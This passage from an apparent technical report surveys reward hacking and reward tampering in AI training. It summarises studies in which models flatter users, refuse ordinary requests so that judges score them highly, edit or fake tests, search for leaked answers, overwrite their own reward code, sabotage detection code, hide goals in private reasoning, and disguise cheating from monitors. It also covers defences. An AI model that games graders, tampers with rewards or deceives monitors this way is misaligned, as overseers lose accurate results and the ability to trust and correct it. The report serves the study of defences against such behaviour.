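$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the predictor. With both methods, the gold reward rises, peaks and falls, while the predicted reward keeps rising. If the formulas continue to hold, best-of-$n$ sampling loses all its gains at twice the distance where the gold reward peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

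With larger predictors, gold reward peaked higher and declined more slowly. Training predictors on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The researchers compared only two sizes of language model, and the larger one gained less from the training but didn't exploit the predictor more. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the training early.

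### Why true reward rises and then falls

Random error in the predictor isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A reply whose predicted reward is 2 points above average then has a true reward 1 point above average, on average, because noise accounts for half the difference. Selecting more strictly for predicted reward therefore still raises the true reward, on average by half as much as the predicted reward.

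The true reward falls only if the predictor's errors get worse as the replies become less like those in the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the predictor may learn to reward length without limit. Training then keeps making the answers longer, even after the extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to account for most of the $\beta$ term in their formulas, and random error to account for part of the gap between predicted and true reward from the start.

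They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a predictor deliberately, and that the curves might not fit models that could.

The curve doesn't always have this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a predictor that adds the same constant to every true reward is wrong about every reply but ranks them all correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. It cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. The shape depends on whether the predictor's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

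The rise and fall has nevertheless appeared in quite different set-ups. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward predictor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical task, the true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score used for training climbed to 72%.

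### How far more feedback helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

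The reasoning treats the quality of each possible reply as a random draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ replies, and the best of $m$ replies lies only about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the achievable gain by 41%. The formula also suggests that $K$, the amount of optimisation, should grow at the same rate as $\log M$, since a smaller $K$ leaves information in the data unused and a larger one makes the agent more likely to exploit the predictor's errors.

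Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, predictors of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, but for the smallest predictor $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training one, and they used no human feedback.

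### When the judge is a language model

Some language models that developers use as judges reason in writing before they give a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this reasoning helps. Their gold standard was the open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, some that reasoned first and some that didn't, to reproduce its scores, and then trained language models against each judge.

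When the judges didn't reason, most of the trained models again eventually got the top score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, but when the researchers read the replies, they found that the best-performing model had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. This worked on gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5.

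This exposes a weakness in measuring against a gold model. A rising gold score shows real improvement only if the optimised model hasn't learned to fool the gold model too. Liu and colleagues made such fooling more likely by training the reasoning judges on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When they left this step out, the trained models fooled only their own judges.

No one could have predicted the difference from the usual accuracy tests either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a smaller judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet training against them had opposite effects on the gold score.

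Arithmetic avoids this problem because its answers can be checked. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school maths problems, using rewards from a judge that saw the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters on problems it hadn't trained on.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after | Solutions that were correct, before and after |
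|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Here accuracy never clearly improved before it fell. In one accepted solution, from a slightly larger model, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones before training were fooled less, but size alone was a poor guide, as the two 7-billion-parameter judges show. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger of the two trained models improved by about 5 percentage points. The smaller one showed no detectable gain, so the judges may not have caused its failure to improve, though the weaker judges probably did cause its decline.

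A judge may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' written critiques with those from people. Even for leading models, 20 to 30% of the correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique. With only two replies to choose from, a judge can often pick the better one without identifying what is wrong with the other. Such a judge does well on a test set, but we have little reason to expect it to keep choosing correctly once training has changed the replies.

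### High scores for nonsense

Reward predictors make their most extreme errors on text far outside ordinary language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that reward predictors score highly. One predictor they targeted, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward predictors, gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 points. The two versions of the search found gibberish that averaged 33.6 and 43.8 points. In the more successful version, all 800 samples outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

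Random text scored about −3, so the predictor doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar. It has specific errors that are very hard to hit by chance but an optimiser can find using only the scores. The researchers deliberately pushed their search out of ordinary language, whereas normal training starts from a model that writes sensible text and usually keeps it fairly close to that starting point. Their result is therefore better evidence of how wrong a leading predictor can be than of what a chatbot is likely to learn.

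### Agreeing with a false belief

For more ordinary behaviour, such as flattery, it is possible to calculate whether training will make it more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual training objective, which is to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta} \times \text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

In this formula $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure and has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in the earlier curves. If training finds the exact optimum, the probability of each reply becomes its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The share of replies with that behaviour then changes by

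$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{\operatorname{E}\!\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the *starting* model's replies. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when it is positively correlated, in the starting model, with the exponential of the reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The predictor gives 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting, and the optimisation pressure is 2.

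| Reply | Starting rate | Reward $r$ | Weight $e^{2r}$ | Rate × weight | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Corrects | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

The new rate of agreement is 2.22 divided by 4.12, or about 54%. At a pressure of 10, it would be 98%. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, a pressure of 2 would raise the rate to less than 3%, so a model that is already confident of the facts changes little under moderate pressure.

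The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose instead that nine in ten agreeing replies get 0 and the tenth gets 3, while every correction still gets 0.5. Agreeing now has the lower average reward, at 0.3. Very weak pressure makes it slightly less common, but a pressure of 2 raises it from 30% to about 87%, because the rare agreeing replies that score 3 get so much weight. A developer who compared only the average scores would have expected agreeing to become less common.

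### Tracing the bias to the raters

The gap between the two rewards comes from the feedback, and optimisation amplifies it. Under the choice formula of Christiano and colleagues, raters pick the agreeing reply about 62% of the time when it leads by 0.5 points. That modest preference is enough to raise the model's rate of agreement from under a third of cases to more than half.

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version, which uses the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one in each comparison, converted into log-odds. If the average of these log-odds is above zero, the predictor will on average give agreement the higher reward, provided the choice formula describes the raters correctly. The average can be negative even when raters lean towards agreement in most comparisons. For example, if they prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine comparisons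 but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average is below zero and the predictor will on average give correction the higher reward.

Raters who like to see users' opinions supported can teach a predictor to reward agreement with users on either side of a debate. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that this bias may be worst when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they are likely to share any mistake in the prompt.

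They tested whether public reward predictors favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and had a language model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had a higher average reward. They then had another model answer the same prompts and picked the one with the highest predicted reward from $N$ replies. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the predictor had favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Optimisation therefore made the model more truthful on most of these prompts. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, which shows how much harm the remaining cases can do in a product.

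Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate is

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the agreeing reply's lead and leaves the rate at 30%. Of all the ways to prevent the increase, this one changes the result of training least.

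The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so a model that was already sycophantic stays that way. It also requires a detector that can identify when the user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them, and agreement is hard to detect if the reply only hints at support. A model trained against such a detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The paper doesn't test the penalty, though it cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

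Another option is to train without raters. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer each true-or-false question several times and predict how its answers would be distributed. An answer earned more reward if it was more common than the predictions implied. After this training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user in 4% of cases, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the reward depends on what the model already believes, so it offers no protection when the model shares the user's mistake.

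### The delusion box

In all of these cases, the predictor scored the agent's real output wrongly. A predictor that scores every input correctly can still give the wrong reward if the input is false. Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme version, which they credit to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau (2011). A highly capable AI builds a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function, so that it controls everything the function receives. It can then feed the function inputs that depict a perfect world for as long as the box lasts. They compare this to people putting on a virtual-reality headset to feel that they are somewhere more interesting.

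They also built a small version into their world of rocks and diamonds. The agent sees only four nearby tiles and earns reward for the diamonds it appears to see in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile. It gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without delivering anything. The agent has tampered with its observations, but the reward function is unaltered and counts diamonds correctly.

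As with the delivery robot's camera, false pictures make it harder for the agent to find its way, and in this grid they increase its reward only once it has found the goal area. If the reward comes from a separate sensor, the agent can falsify that sensor's readings without making navigation harder.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that plans ahead needs an internal summary of its situation to predict what it will observe next. Everitt and colleagues call this summary its belief state. After taping a fake diamond to its lens, the agent can still predict that the diamond will vanish when it removes the tape, so its belief state has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. If the reward function uses that belief state as its input, the agent gains no reward by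 taping the lens.

This works only under several conditions:

- The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the code, the reward function could start to reward the opposite of what the designers want.
- The agent must have no reason to alter its own predictive model, since it could otherwise give itself beliefs that earn more. Everitt and colleagues show how to remove that reason with an objective that ignores future changes to the model. The approach resembles training designs that this report covers later.
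- The agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done. A belief state that exists to predict observations has no reason to represent a diamond that the agent will never see any sign of again.

For a trained neural network, the interpretation condition looks like the hardest to meet, because the network's beliefs don't come in labelled pairs of numbers. Designers would probably have to train a second network to interpret them, and that network would make mistakes. An agent could then earn reward by entering belief states that the second network overrates, just as language models write replies that reward predictors overrate.

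Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward function based on everything the agent has done and seen, so the reward could depend on whether the agent stepped on the special tile. They prove that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in their proof rewards only that policy, so writing it down would require already knowing how to do the task.

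### Correction by fresh feedback

A person who can see the real world has information that a predictor with misleading inputs lacks. Suppose a cleaning robot hangs a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera, and the predictor gives it the maximum score. The owner then walks in, sees the dirt and sends a bad rating. If the predictor receives the robot's whole history, including when it hung the picture, it can learn from that rating to give such histories a low score.

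If the predictor receives only the current image, the owner's rating helps much less. A real clean floor and a good picture of one look the same, so the predictor can only give both the average rating. If the owner gives 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, and half of the clean-looking images are fake, every clean-looking image will score 0.5. The robot will still get as much reward from the picture as from cleaning, with less work.

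Fresh feedback also helps against overrated behaviour, because it covers the new kinds of replies that training has produced. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that developers divide the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new predictor before each one. Applying their formula for reinforcement learning to each round and adding up the results gives

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

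The extra rounds add $\beta d \log k$ to the true reward, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. This estimate assumes that each new predictor is as good as the first was at the start, and it can't hold for unlimited rounds. The new comparisons also have to include better alternatives. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, five rounds slowed the spread of an unwanted habit, but by the end both replies in most pairs showed it.

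All of this depends on the feedback still being accurate. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the refusals fooled the gold judge, so a new predictor trained on fresh labels from that judge would also have learned to reward refusals. The robot's owner has the same problem if they check the floor through the robot's camera.

Suppose the picture fools the owner in a share $c$ of the ratings, and the predictor now receives the robot's whole history. With enough ratings, the predictor's score for hanging the picture settles at $c$. If real cleaning earns 1 point but the robot loses 0.3 points for the time and battery it uses, and it loses nothing for hanging the picture, then hanging the picture earns more whenever $c$ is above 0.7. Further ratings from the same owner only bring the predictor's score closer to $c$. Someone has to look at the floor without using the camera to bring that score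 down to zero.

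## Can an agent rewrite its reward predictor or its reward?

A robot that hangs a picture in front of its camera still needs a reward predictor that gives the picture a good score. A robot with access to its own software wouldn't need the picture. It could tamper with the reward predictor by replacing it with a program that gives everything the maximum score, or tamper with the reward signal by leaving the predictor alone and overwriting its output.

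The classic example of overwriting the signal comes from the 1950s, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. Some rats pressed it more than a thousand times an hour. The lever directly gave them the reward that a rat normally gets only by doing something useful, such as finding food.

Software can give an agent a way to change its reward even if nobody designed one. One player used a bug in Super Mario World to turn the game into a copy of Flappy Bird just by moving characters around. The game has no menu for changing the score, and the player has only the ordinary buttons, so a designer could easily have believed that playing well was the only way to get points.

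### Why a penalty may never arrive

A penalty for tampering can deter an agent only if the agent receives it as reward. Suppose an agent gets 0.6 points per step by working, could get 1 point per step by replacing its predictor, and has 100 steps left. Tampering gains it 40 points, so a penalty of 50 should be enough to deter it. But if the replacement predictor already computes the reward for the step when the penalty is applied, the agent receives 1 instead of −50, and it would still receive 1 if the penalty were 5,000.

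An agent that learns by trial and error will then tamper more often, because the only signal it is trained on is a high reward. An agent that plans ahead can predict that it won't receive the penalty.

The fine does work if it comes from something the agent can't alter. For example, developers might keep a separate record of the agent's actions and compute the reward from it afterwards. Even then, the fine has to exceed what the agent gains before anyone corrects the reward, and that gain has no limit if the agent can set its reward to any number. Some proposed objectives instead remove the reason to tamper, as the next section explains.

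### Models that edited their own reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that had learned milder ways of gaming its reward would also edit the reward itself. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access to a copy of the code that supposedly computed its reward, a situation it had not seen in training.

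The model overwrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also changed a test that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model without the earlier training never overwrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop the milder misbehavior made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The setting was artificial and the rate was tiny, so the experiment is mainly evidence that tampering can develop from milder misbehavior even if nobody rewards the tampering.

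Tampering becomes far more common when training rewards it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A model earned 0.5 points if its program compiled and 3 more if the program passed every test. It also had permission to overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the prompt never suggested this.

Both models tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps of training, but mostly failed because their replacements were still real tests that their own programs couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the models went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time with ones that checked nothing, and this soon became their main behavior for the rest of training. Each model followed this pattern in all five of its runs.

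Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because they earned so little reward from honest work. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, though the weaker Llama did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. Hard tasks are therefore risky because the agent has little honest reward to lose and because developers particularly want to train on them. The experiment doesn't show how often real systems give agents write access to the tests, and Wu and Tang point out that a developer can simply refuse it.

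### Edited tests and copied answers

Developers train coding models on tasks where tests determine the reward. Typically the model receives a copy of a software project with a known bug and earns 1 point if the tests pass after its changes, and nothing otherwise. The tests serve as the reward predictor, and an agent that can edit files may be able to tamper with them by editing them. It may also find the original programmers' fix, for instance in the project's stored history. Copying that fix is gaming rather than tampering, because the tests still work as written.

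*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026), a report on a training system for coding agents, measured how often such shortcuts occurred before defences were added. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard problems, with tests that the agents could read and change. Nine of these problems were ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions.

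| Behaviour | Type | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Edits test files (Du and colleagues) | Tampering | 2.4% to 19.4% |
| Reads the project's history for the fix (Du and colleagues) | Gaming | 4.6% to 20.5% |
| Downloads the fix (Du and colleagues) | Gaming | 1.9% |
| Modifies the testing files, ordinary problems (Gabor and colleagues) | Tampering | 0% to 0.7%, depending on the agent |
| Writes in answers to known tests, ordinary problems (Gabor and colleagues) | Gaming | 0% to 2.1% |
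| Writes in answers to known tests, ambiguous problems (Gabor and colleagues) | Gaming | 22% to 44% |

Programmers routinely update tests along with the code, so an edited test file is not always an attempt to cheat. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, only Google's Gemini CLI modified the testing script, and the program it submitted passed even the original tests. Gemini CLI also deleted testing files in 3.4% of the ordinary problems after solving them, apparently to tidy up. The high figures for ambiguous problems come from only nine problems, but they fit Wu and Tang's finding that agents cheat more when honest work earns little reward.

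The three commercial agents used models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also ran newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a common set-up and found no significant overall trend in cheating over time. Later versions of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less, but they also solved more of the problems, so they may have had less occasion to cheat and might still cheat on harder problems.

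A 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, described models that tampered with scoring code, according to Ghosh (2026) in *Signed RL Environments*. It also described models that found leaked solutions and copied the grader's answers, according to Gui (2026) in *Coding or Cheating?*.

Gui then tested whether models would look for a leaked solution when none existed. The 20 tasks came from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui blocked the network, removed all later history from the projects and let the models read files but not change them. Nearly all of the nine models still searched for the answer on some tasks. They looked through the project's history, then its raw storage, and then the rest of the computer. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui's method flagged on only one task, for inspecting installed packages. That was reasonable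 because the task was to repair a faulty build.

The models searched for answers most on the hardest tasks, often after an honest attempt had stalled. One reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it by varying the models' training. Some of the actions Gui counts as searching, such as listing installed libraries, could also be part of honest work.

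### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learns to fake passes on programming tasks can start to misbehave in other ways too. The researchers first taught a model about several ways to cheat a grader, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

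After the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to passing those tasks, in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it gave a harmless answer while describing harmful aims in its private reasoning in about half of its responses.

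The researchers tested several remedies. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training did better. The researchers also tested inoculation prompting, which permits the cheating during training. The model then cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that much of the harm comes from what the model learns about itself when it cheats against instructions. The percentages come from a model deliberately prepared to discover the cheats, so they aren't estimates for any product.

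Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a similar design with four small open models. All four learned to cheat, and instructions forbidding it delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. When the models had learned the tricks from documents, the two based on Qwen hid or disguised about 30% of their cheating in their written reasoning, and those based on Llama and Gemma hid or disguised nearly all of theirs. In a separate check, one Qwen model could still identify the tricks as cheating, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

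### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so one agent can copy another's cheats. Hu and colleagues showed programs written by two of their trained models to other models that hadn't received this training. One of the trained models mostly added a configuration file that made failed tests appear to pass, which is tampering. The other mostly ended the tests early with a signal of success, which is gaming because it exploits a weakness in an unaltered grader. The table gives the share of new programs that contained a confirmed cheat when each model saw ten examples.

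| Model that saw the examples | Source that altered test reports | Source that ended tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The first trick probably spread better because such files look like a normal part of a project. Some models may have copied it because it seemed useful, without intending to cheat. GPT-5.5 had a low rate of cheating, but when its first attempt failed and it could revise its program after seeing the errors, it cheated in up to about a quarter of cases.

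Whether a rare trick dies out depends on how easily agents copy it and how often they can succeed without it. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs contain the trick, and each agent sees $k$ of these programs. The chance that its examples include the trick is about $kx$. If an agent that sees one such example copies it with probability $q$, and agents that see none write a passing program with probability $u$, the share in the next round is about

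$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,q}{u}\,x$$

With five examples and a copying probability of 0.1, the share of programs that use the trick doubles each round if agents solve 25% of the problems honestly. If agents solve 80% honestly, the share shrinks by more than a third each round because honest programs displace those that use the trick. The formula holds only while few programs use the trick.

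In experiments, cheating on hard problems persisted after the original source had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trick of ending tests early became more common along the chain. The copied programs also contained more comments justifying the trick, and the comments were more persuasive. A team's coordinator can make the cheating worse by assigning more work to agents with high pass rates, as several of the models tested by Hu and colleagues did.

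*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that agents in a team can cheat more often without copying one another. Its agents received programming problems with one faulty test and were told not to write code just to pass it. Working alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected programs, 33% broke it in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. The cause was a promise in the teams' instructions that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were given the same promise and an empty record. All of this was gaming, because the agents did not change the faulty test.

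Code review helps stop the spread. When Hu and colleagues asked agents to check their own programs for cheating, every model cheated less, though most still cheated sometimes. A separate reviewing model blocked most of the remaining cheats but also rejected some legitimate solutions. Most reviewing models let more cheats through when they were shown that a program had passed the tests.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

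The simplest defence is to deny the agent access to whatever determines its reward. Du and colleagues withhold the tests until the agent has finished and undo any changes it made to test files. They also hide the project's later history while the agent works, and run the firewall from a separate program that the agent can't modify. They don't report how often the shortcuts occurred after these changes, so their figures are better evidence that the defences were needed than that they worked. They also found a problem that restricting the agent wouldn't solve. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grader itself applied the correct fix, so the agent could earn the reward whatever it did.

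Leaks are easy to miss. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi's developers cleaned up their training environments and then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses. It found many they had overlooked, so they repeated the clean-up until it found no successful exploit in any environment. During training, another model compared attempts by the agent being trained and gave zero reward to those it confirmed as cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training.

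That figure includes only cheating the grader recognised. Gui found that the smaller MiMo-V2.6 model still searched for leaked answers on several tasks. Gui also cites a post by the testing company Vals AI, which claims in the title that two-thirds of MiMo v2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If the post refers to the same training tasks, the hack agent's failure to find more leaks was poor evidence that none remained.

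A test of the finished program can't detect whether an agent broke rules about how it does its work. Ghosh therefore computes the reward from a record that the agent can't change. A separate program attaches a digital signature to each command and network request, so any later alteration is detectable. In one task, agents had to replace a leaked password-like key without opening certain files that held other secrets. The record showed that they opened one of these files in 11 of 24 attempts, usually while searching the whole project for the old key. Adding a paragraph that repeated the rule at the relevant point and explained that such a search breaks it reduced the count to 0 of 24.

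A grader can be unreliable even when the record is reliable. Before releasing a task, Ghosh checks that honest solutions earn the full reward and that scripted cheats earn nothing. The released tasks have 40 of these cheats in total. One cheat, which disguised a secret by writing it backwards, initially earned the full reward. In 127 attempts at eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 took no shortcut that the graders would have rewarded. But nobody has trained a model against these graders, and training is a much harder test because it reinforces any exploit the model finds by chance.

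### Repairing environments during training

If training reveals weaknesses that earlier checks missed, developers can repair them as they appear. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other defences by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 small software projects. The projects had eight kinds of weakness, some of which allowed tampering with the tests, while others allowed gaming.

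Lu and colleagues' system looks for signs of cheating, such as edited tests or programs that read stored answers. When it finds one, it lets the agent keep the reward for that attempt, so the agent gains nothing by hiding what it did. A larger model then proposes a repair. The system accepts the repair only if the task's instructions stay the same, the cheat now fails, and a known good solution still passes. If the alarm was false, no repair can meet the last two conditions, since it would have to reject one good solution and accept another. They recorded 448 false alarms, none of which led to a repair.

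| Defence | Cheating during training | Cheating on new, unrepaired tasks | New tasks solved honestly at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a model that reads the agent's reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty based on what the code does | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Removing tasks where an alarm occurs | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Ignoring attempts that raise an alarm | 0.23% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
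| Repairs before training, one project at a time | 37.2% | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Repairs before training, copied to similar projects | 0.05% | 0.3% | 41.7% |
| Repairs during training, copied to similar projects | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

The penalty based on the agent's reasoning failed because the agent learned to give innocent explanations. In one case it described loading stored answers as "cache preheating". The share of passing attempts in which the code matched the stated reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. The penalty based on what the code did almost eliminated cheating, because the agent couldn't alter the program that imposed it or avoid the penalty by changing its explanation.

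Other methods also stopped the cheating, so the main advantage of repairs was that the model learned more. The behaviour-based penalty also penalised many legitimate programs for running slowly, and removing tasks left only 5 of the 256 in use. Lu and colleagues seem to have run each condition only once, so the order of the better methods could change if the experiment were repeated. They also used a single small model, projects in one programming language and tasks without long interaction.

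Some weaknesses came from gaps in what the tests covered. In a separate set of 32 projects, each program faced only two or three tests, and the agent learned formulas that gave the right answers only for those cases. Locking the files couldn't prevent this, because the agent wasn't tampering with them. Generating extra tests when different attempts disagreed reduced this sort of gaming from 22.3% to 2.1%.

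Repairs are much less effective once the agent has learned to cheat. Lu and colleagues began repairing a model's environments after it had trained for 80 steps under the failed reasoning penalty. Cheating on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still cheated in 85.7% of its attempts at new tasks with unrepaired weaknesses.

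## Which training designs take away the reason to tamper?

Locking files and repairing graders stops the kinds of tampering people have thought of, but an agent that still gains by tampering may find another kind. Several proposed designs instead change the agent's objective so that it gains nothing by tampering, even when it is able to tamper.

### Three ways to score a plan

An agent that plans ahead imagines a course of events and scores it, and its designers can choose which version of the reward predictor does the scoring. Everitt and Hutter compared three choices. Let $h$ be the actions and observations in an imagined course of events, and let $\text{RP}(h \mid d)$ be the reward that the predictor gives to $h$ after training on feedback data $d$. Then

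$$R_{\text{now}}(h) = \text{RP}(h \mid d_{\text{past}})$$

$$R_{\text{future}}(h) = \text{RP}(h \mid d_{\text{past}},\, d_{\text{future}})$$

$$R_{\text{default}}(h) = \sum_{\tilde d} P(\tilde d \mid \pi_{\text{default}})\; \text{RP}(h \mid \tilde d)$$

Everitt and Hutter call these three reward functions stationary, dynamic and counterfactual. The stationary one uses the predictor as it is now. The dynamic one uses the predictor as it will be after the feedback that the plan brings about. The counterfactual one uses the predictor as it would have been if the agent had followed a harmless default policy, and $P$ is the agent's estimate of what feedback $\tilde d$ that policy would have produced.

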